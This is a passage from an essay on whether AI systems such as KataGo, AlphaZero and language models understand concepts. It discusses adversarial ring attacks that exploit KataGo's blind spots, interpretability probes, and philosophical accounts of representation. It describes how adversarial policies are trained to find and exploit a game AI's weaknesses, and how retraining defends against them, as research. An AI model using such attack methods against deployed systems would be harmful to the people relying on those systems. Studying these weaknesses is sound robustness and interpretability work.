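The May 2024 attacker won more than half its games even though KataGo searched 16 times as much as the December version. This attacker used a bigger, oblong ring. Others varied the group inside the ring or the stones around it. Human players find these differences minor, and Tseng and colleagues say the defense is easy to explain to a novice. In the nine-round experiment, each retrained KataGo, when allowed a little search, usually beat the attackers it had already met. The next attacker could typically beat it, although three of the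 nine did relatively poorly.

The vision transformer's losses show that this weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board, so the problem isn't limited to very long chains either. The network's design may still matter. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a Go network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. This design significantly reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44 per cent, but the attack still sometimes worked.

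Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this failure. If neither side has learned that a ring can be captured, neither is likely to attack one, so the training games rarely correct the mistake. We would expect this problem from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since a player needs feedback to learn.

Two of the newer attacks may have a simpler explanation. A reader of *Beyond the Board*, an online post about this research, suggested that they delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. In one, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but did less well against more search. The other, a ring attack on the version of KataGo from the nine-round experiment, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.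 More search largely solves these cases, but the original ring attack still won most of its games at 10 million visits.

### Whether KataGo ever had the concept

KataGo's failure to detect the danger to the ring doesn't by itself show that it lacks the concept of a living group, because people who have a concept also misapply it. A beginner who counts a false eye is wrong about whether a group is alive, but on Millikan's account this doesn't show that the beginner lacks the ability to recognise life.

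KataGo's error could have at least three causes. It may have no concept of life, only many clues that work for the shapes it usually encounters. It may have a concept with a faulty boundary, so that one internal state covers most living groups but also doomed rings. Or it may have a sound concept and misapply it, because one part of the network represents the ring as doomed but another part outweighs this information. Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a network can discard a correct calculation in this way.

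Human vision offers a comparison. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. The illusion persists even after people measure the lines. Nobody concludes that they lack the concept of length, because they can use a ruler, accept the result and distrust their first impression.

People also have a blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina and there are no cells to detect light. They don't notice a gap because the brain fills it in from the surroundings, so they can be confidently wrong about what is there. A network can likewise be confident where information is missing, so KataGo's 99 per cent estimate doesn't prove that it lacks the concept of life.

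KataGo has more trouble correcting its error than a person does with an optical illusion. A person can check a line's length with a ruler, which doesn't depend on how long the line looks. KataGo's closest equivalent is its search, but the search relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions, so the network's misjudgement can distort the check too. A person who has lost to a ring attack can also decide to count the ring's free points next time, whereas KataGo's weights don't change until it is trained again.

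The comparison is partly unfair to KataGo, because KataGo couldn't learn from its losses while the attacker trained against it with about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training had used. Nobody can train an attacker against a professional whose memory is wiped after every game, but doing so might reveal odd weaknesses in human players too. It is therefore risky to assume that the human concept of life has no gaps, although people clearly handle rings better.

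The three explanations predict different patterns of results, so researchers could test them by training a probe for life on ordinary groups, matched for size and position, and then applying it to doomed rings. They could also alter the activations that the probe reads.

| Explanation | Reading for ordinary groups | Reading for a doomed ring | Result of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept of life | No single reading works across shapes | Unreliable | No one change has the same effect across shapes |
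| Faulty boundary | Correct | "Alive" | Changing it to "dead" lowers the estimate or makes KataGo defend the ring |
| Sound concept, misapplied | Correct | "Dead" | Weakening whatever outweighs the reading corrects the play |

The existing evidence suggests, though not decisively, that KataGo has a concept of life with a faulty boundary. It judges ordinary groups well enough to beat professionals, which would be surprising if nothing in it tracked whether groups are alive. If its concept were sound and merely misapplied, one repair should have worked for most rings, but repairs for one form transferred poorly to others. A large enough collection of clues could produce the same results, so the probe experiment would be useful.

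Tseng and colleagues go further and write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)". Taken literally, this is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues' comparison shows that some channels in KataGo clearly respond to whether a ring is closed. The network may represent something about the ring but compute the wrong result from it.

Classifying a doomed ring as alive may not be an error if the function of KataGo's internal state is only to register groups that usually survive in self-play, where rings seldom face a serious attack. KataGo's concept would then differ slightly from the human one, though the two would agree on nearly all ordinary groups.

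The failures are stronger evidence against explanatory understanding. A ring, like any other group without two eyes, is in danger because the opponent can fill all its free points. Hills expects someone who understands this reason to apply it to similar cases. A human player who has grasped it doesn't need to be taught again when the ring becomes oblong, but KataGo needed more training.

### A street map that doesn't fit together

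In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar mix of good performance and hidden error outside games. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, which suggested they had learned the street map.

The researchers tested this with two requirements from the theory of simple machines. If two routes to the same destination have reached the same junction, the network should allow the same continuations after both. For example, the same streets should be available to someone leaving a square whether they arrived from the north or the east. If the routes lead to different junctions, the network should identify continuations that are possible from one but not the other. The networks often failed these tests. The researchers reconstructed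 a map to fit one network's routes, and it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

These errors made detours harder to handle. When a network trained on the shortest routes was forced to detour at about 1 per cent of turns, its share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A driver who knows the city can take a detour by using a mental map, but a network that has mainly learned which turns follow which on efficient routes may have no such map.

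One reply is that the network didn't need the rest of the map for the efficient journeys it was trained on. The results partly support this, since a network trained on random journeys coped much better with detours. In Othello, too, the network trained on random games did well on the two requirements, while the one trained on championship games did poorly. Varied examples can therefore produce a more coherent model, and more varied opponents might have taught KataGo about rings. This explains why the taxi network failed, but it still lacked a usable map.

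A later study, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), compares ways of forcing such errors in networks that generate sequences of moves. Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detour chooses the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This leads to unfamiliar positions but isn't designed to cause a mistake directly. One alternative chooses the move after which the network is most likely to make an illegal move. Another chooses the move that makes a probe's reading of the board least accurate.

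Using these attacks together could help distinguish a faulty representation of the board from a misapplied one. If illegal moves occur mainly when the probe misreads the board, the network's representation is probably faulty, but if they occur when the probe reads the board correctly, the network probably isn't using its representation properly. Probes can make mistakes too, so researchers would still need interventions like those on Othello-GPT to confirm either conclusion.

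### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Unlike KataGo, a language model can state a rule in words. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. The title refers to the fake villages that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin built to impress Catherine the Great.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. After a correct definition, the average failure rate was 55 per cent for classification and 40 per cent for each of the other tasks. The classification figure is scaled so that random guessing would score 100 per cent, so the models misclassified a little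 over a quarter of the examples.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. Asked to complete a poem in this form, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When the task was then to check the line, it correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme, so it seems more likely to have misapplied the concept than to have lacked it.

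Mancoridis and colleagues' main argument is that correct answers on an exam may be weaker evidence of understanding when they come from a model than when they come from a person. A few questions can measure a person's understanding because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, and correct answers rule out the likely ones. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does. In Go, for example, KataGo can beat professionals but can fail to recognize that a surrounded ring of stones can die, which a person that strong would certainly know.

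The assumption about people is open to question, since students also recite definitions they can't apply. Some failures may also come from the difficulty of the task. Writing a line of verse that rhymes, makes sense and fits the metre takes more than knowing what a rhyme is. The study shows that a definition is poor evidence of the ability to use a concept, but not that the models lack every part of the concept.

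The main test used models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models may have different error rates, but it is still worth testing whether they can use the concepts they can define.

### When a claimed inability expires

Scores on ARC-AGI, a series of tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, show how quickly a conclusion about current models can become outdated. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Readers could easily have concluded that these models couldn't form new concepts by exploring.

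The foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model had reached 30.16 per cent by 24 July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test and 99.9 per cent in another on 3 September.

The two September scores differ because the tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games by passing it information and carrying out its actions. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair way to compare models. The higher one comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that the difference is not progress over time.

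A failure in the standard harness may therefore mean that the model lost track of earlier observations, even if it could have worked out the rule with those observations in view. Conversely, the higher score may be partly due to the harness. AlphaGo's ratings with and without search raise the same problem, so anyone making a claim about what a system understands has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network together with the software around it.

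The results on rings also apply only to the systems tested, mainly versions of KataGo from 2022 to 2024. A later version might judge every ring correctly, and the old win rates would then be no evidence against it. But success on known rings wouldn't show that it had grasped why rings die, since earlier versions also learned to beat attacks they had already faced. A better test would use kinds of ring that were absent from its training.

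## Teaching a machine's concepts to human experts

KataGo missed something about rings that any strong player can see, but human knowledge has gaps too. In 2017 the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo and said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong", as Gobet and Sala (2019) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. McGrath and colleagues used probes to find human concepts in AlphaZero, but probes are little help in finding concepts people have missed, because a probe needs labels and nobody can label a concept that people don't have.

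In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. If a player can learn such a concept from examples and apply it to new positions, the network has probably learned something more general than a list of good moves. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

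### From lines of play to a concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and minimal, with nothing irrelevant attached. Someone who has the concept of a beak, for example, can use it to identify beaks on birds. The researchers test for concepts by transfer, counting a pattern as a concept if teaching it to another person or program helps that learner with a new task. Millikan's same-tracking doesn't require transfer, since a player might recognise living groups perfectly and be unable to pass the ability on.

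The concepts they wanted were ideas behind plans, which take several moves to carry out. AlphaZero's tree search keeps a record of the line of play it preferred and of the lines it rejected, and the network produces a list of activations for every position along each line. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that gives each position in the preferred line at least as high a score as its counterpart in a rejected one:

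minimise |v| so that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and the rejected line, and |v| is the total size of the weights. Suppose a layer has three activations, which are (2, 0, 1) and then (3, 1, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 0, 2) and then (1, 2, 1) along the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) are enough to separate the two lines, because they give scores of 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the rejected one. A list of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so the procedure has to exclude it. The researchers implement minimality by keeping |v| small, as in the earlier sparse probes of AlphaZero.

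Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reversed the inequality for these plans. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

### Two filters

A direction that separates two lines of play may be useless because it fits only one position. This can easily happen in a layer with many activations, and one of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384. They therefore tested whether another network could learn anything from each candidate direction.

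For each candidate concept, the researchers collected further positions, called prototypes, in which the same weights separate the preferred line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero's network that chose the same best move as the finished network in fewer than a fifth of the positions. They trained this snapshot to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. On the concepts that remained, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the snapshot to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

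The researchers compared these pupils with others that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The pupils that trained on prototypes learned more, but they also learned more about random positions. The prototypes may therefore be useful partly because they make good chess lessons in general, regardless of the idea they share.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the directions in which activations vary across human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games:

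novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions were used. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Some independent evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. In the layer with 16,384 activations, positions from its games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games, although the boards themselves varied about equally. But this count includes all variation, useful or not, and a direction that is rare in human games may still correspond to an idea that humans have had. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to known ones, such as the sacrifice, and that the novelty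 may lie in the positions where AlphaZero applies them.

### Four grandmasters

The four players rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players, and all have held a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The players first looked for the best continuation without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them an explanation or told them which puzzles belonged together.

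| Player | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives only percentages, and it lists the fourth player's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 out of 16. The journal version gives the counts, with 15 puzzles for that player, but still reports a gain of 6 points when its counts imply 9. Both versions give a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which seems to count the first set twice because the players saw it again with the answers.

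The journal version also makes more cautious claims than the preprint. The preprint's abstract presents the work as showing that people can learn from such hidden knowledge, while the journal abstract calls the test with grandmasters a "preliminary human study" and the result a proof of concept.

### One concept learned and one not

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards. As far as the researchers can describe it, the concept is to use small tactical threats to gain a lasting advantage, often by improving where the pieces stand.

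In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had wanted it. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6, which leaves the king less well protected. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This sacrifice leaves White better with the pawn on h6, but would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

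Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move. It prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common.

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. In it, AlphaZero puts space, the room its pieces have to move in, ahead of material. Chess players already know that space can make up for a lost pawn. The hard part is presumably judging when it does, and four examples may be too few to teach that.

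### How much the scores prove

With four puzzles per concept, a change in the score on one concept means little. A player who learned nothing and always had a one-in-four chance of solving a puzzle would still go from none right to two or more on about 8 per cent of concepts, or about one of the 13 the study tested. The overall rise, from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, is harder to attribute to luck.

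Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the journal version reports a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the average) of 0.12. That looks too small, because if the 13 concepts count as separate observations, the published breakdown implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but it would be much less certain than with a standard error of 0.12.

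Even a real improvement might not come from learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen strange answers, a player may start to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that top players look for hidden ideas anyway. A control group that studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves with no concept in common could have settled the question. The experiment with people had no such group, though the experiment with networks made a similar comparison by training some student networks on random positions.

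The study also counts an answer as correct only if it matches AlphaZero's choice. That choice is usually a good guide because AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster, but in some positions another move may be just as strong. A grandmaster may also prefer a slightly worse move because a tired opponent will find it hard to answer, whereas AlphaZero's training did not reward such choices.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

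Go offers far more data, because its professionals have studied with programs like AlphaGo for years. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes such programs as ubiquitous in serious study. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game:

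quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's preferred move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 49 per cent, the player scores 97. Players' average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017.

Players also began to play novel moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it creates a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in their records. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, with adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Other moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which made novel moves almost as good as the others on average.

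The professionals might only have been copying. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of an AlphaGo-style program, and suggest that people copy the program's solutions and keep them in use. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorised moves could explain the whole improvement:

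- About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60 per cent improved as well.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Quality rose even for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.
- Players still appeared to innovate earlier when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records of what had gone before.

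These results rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which players reproduce whole openings, but not copying on a smaller scale. A professional who has memorised a program's corner sequence can play it in an otherwise new game, much as chess masters recognise familiar chunks in positions they have never seen. A move borrowed from another program could also differ from KataGo's first choice and still score well. And since KataGo does the scoring, a player who learned to favour the moves it rates highly would score better even where those ratings were wrong.

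The timing of their improvement suggests that Go players learned from a free program that came out in early 2017. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of Go moves stayed fairly stable until then and rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with the largest gains among younger players. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly while their peers did. The comparison isn't perfect, because military service may also leave less time for study.

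AlphaGo's games against Lee were public from March 2016, so if seeing the moves had been enough, the improvement could have started sooner. Players with a program on their own computers can also see how it would answer other moves they think of. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier paper from Shin's group, concludes that observing a program's reasoning seems to improve human decisions. Asking "what if?" is closer than memorising a move to how Hills and Grimm describe coming to understand something. But the Go records can't show which ideas the professionals took from the programs, or whether those ideas correspond to anything inside a network.

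### Who supplied the understanding

The best evidence that AlphaZero held something learnable comes from teaching its concepts to an earlier version of the network. That version had no chess books or human vocabulary to draw on, yet it learned more from the prototypes than from random positions. The positions that a concept's weights pick out must therefore share some regularity that carries over to new cases. But because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the regularity might suit AlphaZero's way of processing a board better than a person's. The grandmasters' scores are weaker evidence that people can use it too.

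There is also a good case that the understanding was the grandmasters' own. They never saw the weights, only positions and moves, which a machine like Blockhead could have supplied from a table of perfect chess moves. A strong player might study the table's answers, notice a common idea and apply it elsewhere, but the table would still have no concepts. Astronomers likewise learned the laws of motion by observing the planets, which understand nothing. If understanding requires explanation, the researchers supplied that in the bishop puzzle. AlphaZero produced the line of play, and they explained that it depends on the pawn at h6.

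The comparison with a table overlooks how Schut and colleagues chose which puzzles belonged together. They used directions in AlphaZero's activations, whereas a table has no way to sort its positions by the idea behind the best move. It seems most likely that the grouping came from the network and the reasons came from people. The study can't confirm this, because the players received their puzzles unlabelled and had to find any shared idea themselves. Researchers could test it by giving one group of players puzzles sorted by AlphaZero's directions and another group ungrouped puzzles that were equally hard and surprising. If players learned more from the sorted puzzles, the network's grouping would be part of the reason. Researchers would still need interventions to find out whether AlphaZero relies on those directions when it chooses a move.

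A failure to teach a concept is weaker evidence than a success, because the failure may be due to the pupil's limits. Nordic Go Dojo's *How should we learn from the AI?* suggests that people divide a Go board into parts, evaluate each one and weigh them against each other, while programs can treat the whole position as one. It leaves open whether a person can learn to play the whole board as well as a program does. If nobody can, a program could rely in every game on a concept that no human pupil would ever learn.

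## Which notion of understanding interpretability needs

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has challenged people to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unusual strategy such as mimic Go, in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the weights. The program must be the current best, so explaining an earlier champion earns only a silver medal.

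Teaching grandmasters a few of AlphaZero's ideas would be a small step towards meeting the challenge, which covers all of a program's ideas. The challenge also raises the question of what it means for a program to know something about its game, which the chess study did not need to answer.

### Why the weights are not enough

Anyone can download KataGo's weights, which in one sense contain everything it has learned. A person with enough time could use them to predict every move by doing the arithmetic, and running a second copy of KataGo would give the same predictions much faster. Neither method would meet the challenge, because the person would find out how KataGo handles mimic Go only by working through each game, and would still have no idea why it plays as it does.

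Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make the same point about neural networks in general. Researchers can see the exact computation a network performs, but hardly anyone regards this as understanding the network. A complete list of its parts and their connections might not help much either. Biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone does not explain how the worm works.

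A description can also be too general. The claim that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position may be true, but an opponent can't use it to predict when a sacrifice will come. Chess players use words such as "fork" (an attack on two pieces at once) because these words apply to many positions but still exclude most. Hewitt and colleagues think explanations of networks should aim for a similar level of detail.

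It may be impossible to explain all of a Go program at that level. Part of its skill could consist of 20,000 weak clues, each with its own weight, and there may be no shorter way to describe them. Chess endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, raise the same difficulty. A person can fully understand how a computer built such a table and still be unable to explain a particular win.

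It would also be hard to know when someone had met the challenge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes attempts to explain small networks that were far simpler than KataGo. They were trained on group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes modular addition. Researchers proposed an explanation in 2023. Others called it incomplete in 2024 and offered an alternative, and a third team found both explanations incomplete in 2025.

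An easier version of the challenge would be to build a system that correctly explains any move or position on request, so that no person would need to know all the answers. But its builders would still have to decide what counts as knowledge in KataGo. A number inside the program that rises when a group is safe might be knowledge about safety or a by-product of some other calculation.

### Concepts that may have no name

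The survey defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that remains identifiable in different contexts. The idea of a financial institution is a concept in this sense because it stays much the same from one sentence to the next, unlike the word "bank", which can also mean the side of a river. The survey defines a feature as a structure in a network's activations that predicts when a concept is present and affects the behaviour associated with it.

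On this definition, a concept doesn't need to match anything people have a word for. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that even concepts they seem to share differ on close inspection. They suggest that AlphaGo may have played move 37 because of a general pattern that people don't yet understand. This is possible, but one move is poor evidence for a reusable unit, because the search could have reached it by combining many evaluations with no single idea behind them. Schut and colleagues' method is better suited to finding unnamed concepts, because it keeps only directions that help another network with new positions.

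Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for a network's concepts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model, which became known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment_M", with M for machine. The new label reminds researchers that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet examined. If they use the familiar word, they are more likely to see what they hoped to find.

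Hewitt and colleagues tested invented words on a language model, which converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it. They added new words and trained only the numbers for these, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One word then controlled the length of the model's responses, and another made them more varied. A third, "good_M", stood for the model's own standard of a good response, and the researchers used it to explore that standard. The experiment is better evidence of control than of understanding, since a person could use "good_M" successfully without knowing what it means. The researchers accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

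Some critics say existing words are enough, because a long description can express any new idea. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but reply that conversation would be very difficult if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. That is a good reason to invent words, though it only shows that new words are convenient. Their title makes the stronger claim that people *can't* understand AI with the words they have.

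The survey's definition includes some of what philosophers require of a concept. A system must be able to recognize the same thing on different occasions, and the definition of a feature adds that it must play a causal role in the network's computation. Evans requires a system to combine its concepts freely, but the survey's definition doesn't. Nor does it require the system to have reasons for applying them. These omissions matter little when researchers want to trace how a network adds two numbers.

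The lack of an account of error is a bigger problem. If a feature responds to doomed rings as well as living groups, the definition gives no way to tell whether the network is misapplying the concept "alive" or correctly applying a slightly different one.

### What a feature is about

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some of the confusion to the word "feature". Researchers use it both for a pattern inside a network and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content. In a Go network, a direction in the activations could be a vehicle whose content is that a group is alive, and researchers could find that direction but still be wrong about what it stands for.

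Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives a representation its content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. An image network might have a state that responds to cats and also to a cat-shaped cushion. Either the state represents cats and its response to the cushion is an error, or it represents cat-shaped things and the response is correct. A record of what activates the state is consistent with both interpretations.

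Yetman and Williams require that a representation help cause a system's behaviour in a way that explains its success. This condition rules out states that affect nothing, but it is less helpful with the cat-shaped cushion. If nearly every cat-shaped thing in the network's training pictures was a cat, the network would have succeeded equally well by tracking cats or by tracking cat-shaped things.

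The philosopher Jacqueline Harding used theories of content to develop advice about which probes and interventions to use. She criticizes iterative null space projection, in which researchers train a linear probe for a property, remove the direction it relies on from the activations, and repeat until linear probes can no longer find the property. If the network then performs worse, they may conclude that it was using the property. Harding argues that the method can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from a confounding one. In Go, for example, removing everything that predicts whether a group is alive might also remove information about the group's size, and either loss could explain worse play.

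Other philosophers think content can come from a match in structure, as a map represents a city because its layout corresponds to the streets. Beckmann and Queloz looked for such a match in Othello-GPT. When they flattened the directions that probes had found for the 64 squares into two dimensions, the squares fell into rows and columns like those on the board. But they did not test whether the network uses this arrangement. Li and colleagues had also seen a weaker version of the pattern with probes trained on random mixtures of the moves, so the probing method may create some of it. The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board are much stronger evidence of representation, because they changed the network's moves to match what the rules allow on the edited board.

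### Three levels, and whether a circuit can grasp a principle

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three levels of understanding in language models, each with its own kind of internal mechanism. The last column applies their levels to Go.

| Level | What the model does | Their main example | A possible equivalent in Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Brings different appearances of a thing under one feature | The Golden Gate Bridge feature | A feature for living groups of any shape |
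| State of the world | Connects features into facts, and in some cases updates them | Othello-GPT's record of the board | A record that the corner group is now alive |
| Principled | Replaces memorised cases with a compact circuit | Modular addition by rotation | A circuit that works out life from the chance to make two eyes |

The framework makes disagreements easier to locate, because someone can accept one level and reject another. But "understanding" fits some cases better than others. In a simplified example, Beckmann and Queloz describe how one strong connection from a bridge feature to a San Francisco feature could store the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. A child can know this fact without understanding anything about bridges or California. A single link is also much less than the connected knowledge that Kvanvig requires. Othello-GPT is a better example of understanding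 because it combines the states of several squares to predict a legal move.

At the highest level, Beckmann and Queloz claim that the modular-addition circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding in functional terms. The circuit relies on facts about geometry, covers thousands of sums with one rule, takes up less space than a list of answers and works for new sums, all of which they count as signs of having found a principle.

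An ordinary clock does all of this when someone adds hours by moving its hand forward. It relies on the geometry of a circle, uses no list of sums and works for additions nobody has tried on it. Few people would say it grasps addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network found its method during training, while a clockmaker designed the clock. The two did acquire the method differently, but a person taught the method could grasp it as well as one who discovered it.

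The other things a system can do with the principle seem more important. A person who grasps clock arithmetic can switch from a 12-hour clock to a 24-hour one, or work out which number was added to get a given result. The network's circuit handles changes in the two numbers it receives, but its step sizes depend on dividing by 113, and it outputs only remainders. It couldn't do the same sums with 114 in place of 113 without more training. The circuit therefore has only a small part of the ability Grimm describes, and "implements the principle" would be a more accurate description than "grasps the principle".

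Beckmann and Queloz partly anticipate this objection by distinguishing crystallised understanding, which training has fixed, from fluid understanding, which lets a system find and apply new principles to new kinds of problems. They think the circuit has only the first kind. They also write that language models are usually worse than people at discovering rules on the spot, though recent ARC-AGI-3 scores have weakened that claim. The distinction is useful, but people's crystallised knowledge is usually less isolated than this circuit. For example, a pupil who learned long ago how clocks work can use that knowledge to plan a journey.

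### Why a good circuit may not earn trust

Beckmann and Queloz caution that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control. When Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it uses at least two routes. The words "plays" and "sport" make several sports more likely, including basketball and football. The name "Michael Jordan" makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives.

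In that case the routes work together, but they can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly. Other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the content is, can override it. As a result, the models are less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a similar one concluding that apples are fruits.

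Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also use shortcuts, but they think people, unlike models, can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. A model's correct answers don't show which mechanism produced them, and even when researchers have identified a circuit, a cruder one may determine the output instead. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that whatever understanding a language model has can't justify giving it the trust we give to minds that work more economically.

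Their argument is a convincing warning against inferring reliability from one good circuit, and Leela's forgotten puzzles clearly show how that inference can fail. But trust doesn't always require understanding. People rely on chess endgame tables, which understand nothing, because others have checked them completely. Nobody can check a program's move in every Go position or a language model's answer to every question, so the internal mechanism matters more in those cases.

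### Whether the field needs philosophers

Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability needs philosophy as a continuing partner. Their best evidence is a line of experiments that changed after philosophers criticised it. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised badly. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide suitable behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the generalisation problem and intervened on the activations to test whether they affected the model's outputs.

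Research on introspection developed in a similar way. Early studies measured whether models described themselves accurately. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model could do this without access to its own states, because its training text contains many descriptions of systems like it. He later worked with interpretability researchers on a stricter test of whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs.

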